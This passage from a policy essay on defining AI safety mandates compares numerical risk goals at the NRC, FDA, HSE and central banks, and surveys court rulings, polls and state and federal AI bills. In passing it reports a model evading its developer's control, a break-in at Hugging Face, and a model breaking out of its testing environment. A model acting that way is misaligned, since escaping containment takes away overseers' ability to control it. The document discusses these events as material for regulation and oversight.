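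After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety called for numerical goals and drafted some in 1980. The commission held two workshops with industry, academics and public interest groups, published a proposal, tested a revised version for two years, and adopted its final goals in 1986, 32 years after the Atomic Energy Act.

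The goals say that people near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and the NRC gave this a number. The average person living within a mile of a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident of no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 1 person in 2,000 each year, the ceiling is

0.001 × (1 ÷ 2,000) = 1 in 2 million a year.

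A second figure applies the same 0.1% ratio to cancer deaths among people within 10 miles.

The commissioners could have chosen very different limits, as rival proposals show. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, suggested a limit on individual risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, about 20 times looser than the ceiling in this example. Two engineers at General Atomic suggested two possible limits for society as a whole, depending on how strict a policy the country wanted. For accidents with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 per reactor, one allowed 100 cancer deaths and the other 0.1.

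The advisory committee also wanted large accidents to count for more than their death toll, by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. This would break the tie between the two imaginary systems that each caused 0.1 expected deaths a year. The system with a 1-in-100 chance of killing 10 people would score

0.01 × 10^1.2 ≈ 0.16,

while the one with a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing 10,000 would score

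0.00001 × 10,000^1.2 ≈ 0.63.

The NRC did not adopt this weighting. Both of its figures measure risk to individuals, so they stay the same whether 500 people live near a plant or 50,000. The NRC also set no goal for land contamination, so a plant could meet both figures and still have an accident that left a town uninhabitable. Appointed commissioners made these value choices in a policy statement rather than a law.

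The NRC never used its numerical goals to define "adequate protection". In 1990 the commissioners decided that adequate protection was a case-by-case finding and needed no general definition. They also refused to make meeting the goals a condition of a licence, because the calculations were too uncertain. In practice, the NRC presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it follows the detailed regulations, and uses the goals to judge whether those regulations are good enough.

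In its 1986 policy, the NRC proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation, but it did not define "large." NRC staff worked on a definition until 1993, then gave up after finding that any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the health goals it was supposed to serve. They relied instead on two simpler figures: a yearly chance of core damage of no more than 1 in 10,000, and a chance of no more than 1 in 10 that the containment would then fail.

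### Adding a second objective

In 1974, Congress split up the American agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation, later described the law as giving it "only one mission", protecting the public and the environment. In July 2024, the ADVANCE Act required the NRC also to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power's new rule book* (2026), this was the first widening of the NRC's mission since 1974.

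In *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083*, Christopher Hanson emphasised that Congress had not changed the NRC's independence or expanded its authority. But the wording of the agency's mission statement has changed, as World Nuclear News reports in *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*. The old statement promised "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", while in the new one the NRC protects the public by "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology. One NRC commissioner compared adequate protection to the strike zone in baseball, arguing that the agency must approve a plant once it reaches that standard, "no more and no less".

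President Trump went further in May 2025, when he ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations with a focus on balancing safety against benefits to the economy and national security (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). He also told the NRC to reconsider its rule that radiation doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable".

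In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping that rule, which makes operators keep reducing exposure below the maximum dose, as ALARP does in Britain (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, Associated Press). The maximum doses would stay the same, and the NRC would replace the rule with specific precautions that become stricter as a worker's dose approaches the limit. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". The change was still pending in late August (Brumfiel 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*).

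This history gives some support to a single objective, because adding a second purpose required a vote in Congress. But "adequate protection" has stayed in the statute throughout, and a president and a commission could propose to change how much avoidable radiation workers receive without asking Congress to amend that phrase.

### A zero-risk rule for food

Congress itself set the limit for cancer-causing food additives at zero. The Delaney clause of 1958 forbids officials to treat an additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. The clause covers only one kind of harm and leaves the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) almost no value judgments to make.

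The rule became less practical as scientists learned to detect smaller quantities and weaker effects. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder tumours in rats. Consumers objected, and within months Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. Researchers later concluded that saccharin caused the tumours through a process specific to rats, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

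The FDA tried to exempt two dyes, which fell under a similar clause, because their risks were trivial. It put the lifetime cancer risk at 1 in 9 million for one and 1 in 19 billion for the other. In 1987 a federal appeals court accepted that the risks were tiny but ruled that the law allowed no exception. In 1992 another court reached the same conclusion about pesticide residues in processed food. In 1996 Congress moved pesticides to a different standard, a "reasonable certainty" of no harm. The original clause still applies to additives, and the dye clause also remains in force. In January 2025 the FDA used the dye clause to withdraw approval of Red No. 3 because it had caused cancer in male rats, though the agency explained that it did so through a process that does not occur in humans.

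The Delaney clause shows that a legislature can make a value choice itself instead of leaving it to a regulator, and that a crude choice may remain law after the science behind it has changed. But voters could see who was responsible, so when they wanted saccharin back, they complained to Congress, and Congress acted. A similar rule for frontier models would probably ban all of them, because it would cover every model with any chance of contributing to a catastrophe.

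### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to ensure the safety of their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had already interpreted that phrase in 1949, in a case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway. It explained that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the burden of taking it is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule comes from this test.

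The test sets no level above which an employer must reduce a risk whatever the cost. A public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the act, to publish its view of where that level should be. In 1988 the HSE suggested that the limit is a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Below 1 in a million, regulators do not usually ask for further precautions. The HSE later applied similar figures across industry.

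The tenfold difference between the limits for workers and the public is a choice about how to distribute risk. It assumes that workers know about the danger and are paid for the job, while neighbours may get nothing. Someone who thinks poor workers have little real choice would set the two limits closer together. The HSE put its reasoning out for public comment, but Parliament did not vote on the figures, which are guidance rather than law.

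Accident records helped the HSE choose a limit on the risk of death at work. Even the most dangerous trades, such as deep-sea fishing, had death rates around 1 in 1,000, so a limit at that level would not outlaw ordinary industry. The HSE also counts deaths at work every year, and they have fallen by more than four-fifths since 1974. Part of this fall reflects the decline of mining and heavy industry, but if the HSE had set its standards badly, it would at least have seen the resulting deaths.

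### Price stability

Central banking is the usual model for a single objective. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Bank's first duty in monetary policy is to maintain price stability, and the Treasury must specify at least once a year what that means. Since December 2003 it has meant consumer prices rising by 2% a year. If inflation misses this target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter explaining why.

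The European Central Bank's treaty names price stability as its primary objective but gives no figure, so the bank's own council of appointed officials set one. In 1998 it chose inflation below 2%, in 2003 "below, but close to, 2%", and in 2021 simply 2%, with inflation above or below that target considered equally undesirable. Britain's central bank has much the same objective, but politicians can change its target and take the blame for it.

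Both banks get quick, public feedback. When British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, anyone could tell that the Bank had missed its target without seeing its internal documents. People could still argue about whether the Bank or the price of gas was at fault.

The political philosophers Peter Dietsch and Jens van 't Klooster have argued that even price stability involves unstated choices about who gains and loses. Higher interest rates help savers and hurt people with mortgages. When central banks bought huge quantities of bonds after 2008, they pushed up the prices of shares and houses. If share prices rose by 10%, a household with £500,000 of shares gained £50,000, while a household with none gained nothing directly. Central bankers reply that the purchases also protected jobs, and that elected governments can use taxes to correct the distribution.

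If Dietsch and van 't Klooster are right, critics cannot object to an AI safety mandate merely because it involves choices about distribution, since central banks would fail the same test. The two kinds of mandate differ in degree. People who disagree about how bond purchases affect inequality can still agree on whether inflation was 2%. If a mandate says only "AI safety", choosing between the interests of benefit claimants and those of possible victims of an attack is part of the goal, and no agreed figure shows whether the agency met it.

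| Word or phrase | Who put a number to it | Time from the law to the number | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" workplaces (OSHA) | A judge gave an example, which OSHA adopted | 10 years to the example, 17 to the benzene limit | Illness and deaths among exposed workers |
| "Adequate protection" (NRC) | Appointed commissioners, who kept it out of the legal definition | 32 years | Very few severe accidents; failures of components; calculations |
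| "Safe" food additives (FDA) | Congress | None | Animal tests, which officials could not weigh against benefits |
| "Reasonably practicable" (HSE) | The HSE | 14 years | Yearly counts of deaths and injuries |
| "Price stability" (Bank of England) | Elected ministers | None, as the act requires a figure | Monthly inflation figures |
| "Price stability" (European Central Bank) | The bank's own council | 6 years from the treaty's signing, before the bank set any rates | Monthly inflation figures |

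### What frontier AI lacks

Nuclear power is the closest of these cases to frontier AI, because regulators wanted to prevent disasters they had hardly ever seen. They could still break a reactor down into pumps, valves and pipes, look up how often each one fails, and combine the results. The resulting estimates were not always reliable. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) cites two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that one was about 13 times more likely than the other to have an accident, then recalculated and got a factor of two. Developers cannot yet break a frontier model down into parts with known failure rates, so an AI regulator would begin with less than the NRC had in 1975.

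Deliberate attacks make the problem harder. When the NRC published its trial goals in 1983, it left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because it had no basis for measuring the risk. An AI regulator that left out deliberate attacks would give up much of its job. The first route in the American states' definition of catastrophic risk is help with a biological or chemical weapon, which usually requires somebody who wants to do harm.

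The older regulators also had more time. Reactors run for decades and benzene does not change, so a number that took 17 or 32 years to settle was still useful. The FRONTIER Act would give its Under Secretary 180 days to write the rules for licensing assessors, and AI models would keep changing after that. Each of the older regulators could also measure its main harm in one unit, such as deaths, radiation dose or the rate of inflation, while a regulator responsible for everything that people call AI safety would need many units.

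These gaps are much smaller for present-day harms. An agency could count wrongly refused benefit claims, money lost to fraud, or deaths that followed conversations with a chatbot, and check each year whether the numbers had fallen. But American legislators have mostly left these harms out of their frontier AI laws, and have agreed most easily on the harms for which a regulator would get the least feedback.

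An AI regulator could borrow one solution from the NRC, which checks its risk estimates by tracking core damage rather than waiting for deaths. Core damage happens earlier and rarely hurts the public. If each of 100 reactors has a 1-in-10,000 chance of core damage a year, the country should expect one such accident about every century. Two in a decade would strongly suggest that the estimates were too low. An AI regulator could likewise set a goal for events that come before a disaster, such as a model evading its developer's control. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that some of these events already happen. The regulator would need reports of incidents in which nobody was hurt, but the state laws require few such reports.

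OSHA lost the Benzene case because it had not shown that the existing limit left a significant risk, and an American AI agency with a similar mandate might lose for the same reason. Congress could prevent this by requiring companies to show that their products are safe, as Stevens noted it had done for some toxic substances.

### What American constitutional law allows

Rehnquist objected that Congress had handed over a choice it should have made itself. His objection rests on the constitutional rule that when Congress delegates power, it must give an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever uses it. The Supreme Court has applied this rule leniently and has not struck down a federal law for lacking such a principle since the 1930s. In 2001 it unanimously upheld an instruction to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", and said Congress did not have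 to specify how much pollution is too much.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court kept this approach by six votes to three. Telecoms companies must pay charges that fund phone and internet services in poor and rural areas. Congress set no numerical maximum for these charges, but told the Federal Communications Commission to raise "sufficient" funds for services of certain kinds. Justice Elena Kagan held that a law is valid if it makes clear both the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power. She read "sufficient" as a ceiling as well as a floor. The three dissenters would have required more from Congress.

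"Ensure AI safety" states a general policy, but its boundaries are much less clear. A court uneasy about the phrase would probably not strike down the law. It could instead read "safety" narrowly, as the plurality in the Benzene case read "safe", partly to avoid a "sweeping delegation of legislative power" that might be unconstitutional. Judges would then have decided what the law meant. The American states' definition of catastrophic risk would give a court far less reason to intervene.

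*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, gave judges a larger role by freeing them from deferring to agencies on unclear laws. If Congress left "safety" undefined, a court could adopt its own reading and reject the regulator's. But the Court also accepted that Congress may give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable". Judges then check only that the agency has stayed within its limits and explained its decision. If Congress told the regulator to define "safety", the choice of definition would therefore stay with the regulator.

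The largest change is to regulators' independence. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect the heads of independent agencies from such dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the reasoning probably extends to the leaders of any commission that writes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them. That group would almost certainly include the NRC and any AI regulator that could suspend a model. President Trump had already dismissed an NRC commissioner, Hanson, in June 2025.

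On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to let the governors of the Federal Reserve keep their for-cause removal protection. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the founders' belief that "monetary policy should not be subject to political interference", according to the Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should have this exemption. Roberts based it on history rather than on the clarity of the Federal Reserve's mandate, so Congress could not secure the same protection for an AI regulator by giving it an equally clear objective.

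An American AI safety regulator therefore probably couldn't be the kind of agency for which Tucker designed his strictest tests. This weakens the critics' complaint, because voters could hold the president responsible for what the regulator did. It also weakens the case for delegating, because a president who wanted to help a large company release a risky model could dismiss an official who tried to stop it.

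Congress still has some ways to make a commitment last. The Congressional Research Service suggests that it could require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts, but those rules could also stop a safety regulator from acting when it needed to. A precise objective does not have this drawback. A president can replace the person who applies a statutory limit, but needs Congress to change the limit.

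## How far the public, experts and legislators agree

One of Tucker's tests for giving a purpose to an independent agency is whether the public's preferences about it are broadly settled. Polls show very large majorities for regulating AI, and legislators in three states have passed laws about catastrophic risk with little opposition. Whether AI safety passes the test depends on what people have agreed to. They may agree that a harm is bad, that a regulator should deal with it before other harms, or that preventing it is worth giving up a certain amount of money, growth or freedom.

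Tucker's examples suggest that the test requires more than agreement that a harm is bad. Almost nobody likes polluted rivers, yet Tucker thinks environmental policy fails the test, presumably because voters disagree about what to give up for clean ones. But the test can't require detailed agreement about trade-offs, because financial stability passes even though few voters have a view on how much capital a bank should hold.

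### Whether AI is dangerous

Two polls have found that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In February 2026, 63% of adults told Pew Research Center that it was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). When AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 adults a similar question in late September, 64% said "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

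The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans held this view. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival.

These answers are good evidence that people think AI can do serious harm, but they provide little evidence about priorities, because someone can tell a pollster they are concerned about extinction, deepfakes and electricity bills without choosing between them.

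### Which harms come first

AP-NORC came closer to measuring priorities by asking how important several goals should be to the government. About 8 in 10 adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half gave promoting innovation that rating, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control and jobs, but the environment mattered more to Democrats, and economic growth and competing with China mattered more to Republicans.

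A legislature could reasonably read this as support for a regulator that prevents loss of control. But the public's other top priority, jobs, is missing from the American states' definition of catastrophic risk and from the safety engineers' traditional list of harms. An agency that enforced the states' definition perfectly would do nothing about job losses. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up the killer robots in *Terminator* when he spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, but he said his main worry was losing his work to self-driving trucks.

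Among possible AI catastrophes, the public may fear deliberate misuse more than loss of control. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said the university's poll showed Americans "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. In Habli's terms, such misuse is more a security concern than a safety one.

People are also less willing to act on extinction than on other harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested political messages on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. This suggests that representatives will hear more from the public about jobs and children than about extinction. It doesn't show that people think extinction matters less, because the study tested only how persuasive the messages were.

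Critics of the Catastrophic Conception often say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about existential threats. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated statements about what AI could do, how likely that was and how large the impact would be, although not every experiment included all these questions.

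The headlines about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, however, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

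Participants in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising given that an existential harm could end humanity. A ten-point scale may have too little room to show that one outcome is thousands of times worse than another. A regulator couldn't set its priorities from such ratings, because it would need to know how severe a rare disaster would be.

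The experiments also measured the attention of individuals, who can take on a new worry without worrying less about others, whereas a regulator has to divide a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly argues that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

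Experts prioritise a different set of risks again. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds. Between rounds, the experts could read each other's reasons and revise their ratings. Dangerous capabilities and competitive races between developers tied for the highest expected severity over the next five years, at 3.49 out of 5. Weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information completed the top five.

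The states' definition of catastrophic risk leaves out races between developers, centralised power and false information, so a legislature that followed these experts would write a broader mandate. The experts shared some of the public's concern about work. They gave five risks, including "inequality and unemployment", more than a 10% chance each of a catastrophic outcome even after practical safeguards.

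Even this ranking depends on a value choice. To compare such different risks, the study gave experts a scale on which "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of financial loss. That puts

$100 billion ÷ 1,000,000 = $100,000

beside each death, about 200 times less than the $19.6 million that the states' thresholds put beside each casualty. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors may not be equivalent and that experts may have pictured different harms when they gave the same rating. A financial crash that cost $101 billion would have counted as catastrophic, while an epidemic that killed 900,000 people would have fallen short on deaths alone. A different exchange rate could easily have produced a different top five.

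### What people would give up

Several polls have measured support for AI regulation when the question names a drawback. In 2025 Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% said yes, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. In April 2026 Change Research polled 2,702 registered voters, and a majority preferred stricter regulation even if it meant falling behind China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

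Americans seem willing to accept slower AI progress in return for safety rules. In a Gallup poll, 80% chose that tradeoff, which is much better evidence of a settled preference than answers to a general question about worry. But the question combined safety with data security, so a respondent who cared only about leaked medical records would have given the same answer as one who feared a pandemic. The 80% may therefore disagree about what "safety" means, and a legislature would hide the same disagreement by writing the word into law.

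The public's support for regulation also has limits. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Most people therefore want something between a free market and a ban, a range that includes nearly every serious proposal.

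The options a poll offers can change how much support it finds for strict AI rules. When Minderoo, an Australian charitable foundation, asked Australians to choose between minimal, balanced and strict rules, 53% chose balanced rules and 36% chose strict ones. When the poll offered only two options, 69% chose strict regulation.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a method that makes it harder for respondents to endorse everything. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary policies for AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The policies differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Lundgren and Tallberg could then work out how much each feature affected respondents' choices.

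People chose policies that put safety first roughly 56% of the time and policies that put innovation first roughly 44% of the time, a difference of 12 percentage points. This was about four times the effect of either of the other policy features. Political ideology made no difference. The preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States, weaker in India and not statistically significant in China.

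Respondents leaned consistently towards safety, but by less than Gallup's 80% to 9%. Many chose the policy that favoured innovation when they liked its other features. Well-educated, well-paid respondents in professional or managerial jobs leaned towards safety less strongly than everyone else. Legislators and senior officials mostly come from that group, so they may give up less for safety than the people they represent.

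Unlike these polls, an Australian survey asked how much catastrophic risk people would accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 80% of 933 Australians would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would accept a 50-year delay. But only half refused a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for a solution to climate change and 20 extra years of life.

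In the same survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. If 94% wanted that standard and half did not rule out the 1% gamble, then at least

94% + 50% − 100% = 44%

of respondents gave both answers. Yet somebody who took 100 flights would run a risk of about 1 in 300,000, which is 3,000 times smaller than 1%.

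The answers can be reconciled if people accept more risk for a larger benefit, as the FRONTIER Act's test does. Respondents may also have found such small probabilities hard to compare. Either way, the survey provides no figure that a regulator could adopt as the public's limit. An 80% majority thinks reducing a 5% risk is worth a long delay, but Australians are evenly split on whether a 1% risk is tolerable for a very large reward. Noetel, who favours stronger regulation, reads the survey as showing a large gap between the risk the public will tolerate and the risk experts see. That reading requires agreement only that the present risk is too high, whereas a regulator that had to approve or block a particular model would need to know how much risk is acceptable.

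### What legislators agreed to

Legislators have to vote on a whole text, so their votes should be better evidence of agreement than poll answers. The clearest example is Illinois, where SB 315 passed the House unanimously and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). California's SB 53 is weaker evidence of agreement between the parties because Democrats hold large majorities in both chambers.

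The three states' focus on disasters is weak evidence that their legislators agree catastrophes come first. The laws rely mostly on transparency and, in Illinois, audits, so legislators could vote for them without taking money or staff away from work on discrimination. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, and it does not take effect until January 2028, so its supporters have not yet had to defend its costs.

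The main industry objection in Illinois came from TechNet, which represents technology executives. It said private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, thought it should eventually go further. The auditors check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and Wisor pointed out that a developer could do so and still release something risky. Legislators therefore voted almost unanimously to have developers checked against their own frameworks, without settling how safe a model has to be.

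Agreement was harder to reach when bills limited what developers could do. California's legislators passed SB 1047, which required developers to take reasonable care, but Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill could give people a false sense of security, since smaller and more specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it might hold back useful innovation. He and the bill's author agreed about the harm, but not about which systems to regulate first or how much innovation to put at risk. In New York, Hochul demanded amendments that removed a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk.

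The national debate has been mainly about who should regulate AI and how much of a burden the rules should impose. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws he considered burdensome. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that had them, and called for a single "minimally burdensome" national framework to help the United States keep its lead in AI.

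The order also criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, saying it might force models to give false answers. Many bias researchers see a harm that a regulator should prevent, but the order treated the attempt to prevent it as the danger. The polls on "AI safety" would not have detected this disagreement about whether something is a harm at all. By contrast, the order said that the national framework should not override state laws protecting children, a cause with support in both parties.

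The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act had three House sponsors from each party. It would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Representative Lori Trahan, its leading Democratic sponsor, had already faced considerable criticism over that idea, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Industry, civil society and labour groups soon opposed the draft (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

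Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but objected to giving up state laws that, he said, did much more for children and consumers. NetChoice, an industry group, supported the general effort but thought the draft asked too much of developers, and wanted to change its "aggressive auditing regime".

In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Distrust of politicians doesn't amount to trust in officials, though a supporter of an independent regulator might cite the poll as a reason to keep politicians away from AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability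 to regulate AI. This suggests that confidence in a regulator depends partly on who is president, which an independent agency is supposed to avoid.

### Agreement on a rule without agreement on the reasons

People may not need to agree on priorities or values to agree on a law. In his 1995 article "Incompletely Theorized Agreements", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people who disagree about deep questions often agree on a particular result, and can do so for different reasons that they leave unspoken. One person may want to protect an endangered frog because every species has value, another because the frog keeps insects down, and a third because its skin might yield a medicine. All three can vote to protect the frog without settling which of them is right.

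Sunstein thought this was usually a good way for judges to work, because it lets them decide cases while respecting each other's convictions. He distinguished it from agreement on an abstract principle, where people endorse a word such as "equality" and then disagree about what it requires. A bare duty to "ensure AI safety" would rest on that abstract kind of agreement. The states' definition of catastrophic risk is closer to what Sunstein recommended, since it names particular events that people can want to prevent for different reasons.

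Three senators could vote to make that definition a regulator's mandate for different reasons. One might fear human extinction, another might want to keep biological weapons from the country's enemies, and the third might distrust large technology companies. If a developer added no safeguards to a model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, all three would want the regulator to stop the model's release, and the regulator could act without knowing which senator's reason the law reflects.

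Suppose the model has good safeguards but still has a 1-in-10,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and a foreign competitor will release a similar model next month. The senator who fears extinction would block the American model and seek an agreement with the other country. The senator worried about enemies might allow its release to keep the country's lead, and the one who distrusts technology companies might care most about who pays if something goes wrong. The regulator has to decide whether a 1-in-10,000 risk is "material" without any guidance from what the senators agreed on.

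A rule is easier to apply when its terms are precise, even if people disagree about its purpose. A police officer can enforce a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour without knowing whether legislators wanted to save lives or fuel, and a regulator can tell that 51 casualties exceeds a threshold of 50 without knowing why 50 was chosen. But it can't apply words like "material" or "acceptable" without asking what the rule is for. When judges disagree about reasons, they can often rely on earlier cases, but an AI regulator would have few of these because the disasters it exists to prevent have hardly ever happened.

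Legislators' agreement on an objective can break down when they see what it requires, as happened with the US Endangered Species Act. Congress passed the Act almost unanimously in 1973. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that it barred completion of the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee, because the reservoir would destroy the known habitat of a small fish, the snail darter. The Act's text made no exception for cost. Many members of Congress had not expected their votes to stop a dam, and later that year Congress created a committee that could grant exemptions. When the committee refused one for Tellico, Congress passed another law allowing the dam to go ahead.

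Members of Congress had agreed that extinction was bad, and had written a law that put preventing it first, but they had not agreed on what to give up. Because the law was clear, that question returned to Congress, where elected politicians decided it publicly. If the act had told an agency only to "ensure the safety of species", officials could have weighed the fish against the dam themselves, and Congress might never have had to vote on it.

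## Ways to keep the value choices with the legislature

Legislators who want to make the value choices about AI themselves, as Congress did over the snail darter, can use several drafting devices. Each removes a particular choice from the regulator, but some give it to a developer, an auditor or a judge, who may be even less accountable to voters.

### A closed list of harms

Legislators can close a list of harms to additions by writing that a term "means" the harms listed. If they write "includes" instead, a regulator can add others. The FRONTIER Act's list of catastrophic risks is closed, so an official could not add discrimination to it.

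A closed list leaves out whatever its drafters did not foresee. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it in the same week that a model broke out of its developer's testing environment, as one sponsor, Erin Houchin, noted (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A month later another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill was still in committee, so its sponsors could easily revise it. Once a list is law, only another act can change it, unless the legislature has given someone else that power.

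Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody but Congress could change the list of harms. The Under Secretary could change the thresholds that determine which models and companies the law covers, but only by raising them (U.S. House of Representatives). The bill also tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in efficiency when setting the thresholds, and those advances are usually a reason to lower them. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would, two years later, take

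2 × 10^26 ÷ 9 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25,

which is well below the bill's threshold of 10^26. The later model would be just as dangerous, but the law would not cover it, and the Under Secretary could do nothing about that. The one-way rule protects small companies from an ambitious regulator. It gives the public less protection from a lenient one, who could keep raising the thresholds as long as a court accepted the reasons.

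The Great American AI Act, the June draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, would have required the director of CAISI to recommend each year from 2028 whether to update key definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that California's law has a similar requirement. This lets officials who follow the technology propose changes while legislators make the decision, though they can ignore the proposals.

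The EU AI Act lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list within fields that legislators chose, but Parliament or the member governments can block an addition within a few months. Congress could not copy this veto, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes that bypass the president. Congress can now overturn an official's rule only by passing a law. It could instead require congressional approval before an addition takes effect, but a divided Congress might never approve any.

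### A numerical limit

Legislators could settle much of what counts as acceptable risk by writing numbers into the law. In the FRONTIER Act's benefit test, they could fix the value of a life, whose lives count, and which benefits an assessor may include. In the earlier example, varying those assumptions changed the highest acceptable chance of extinction about 300-fold. With the assumptions fixed, an assessor would mainly have to estimate probabilities, and the evidence for those is thin.

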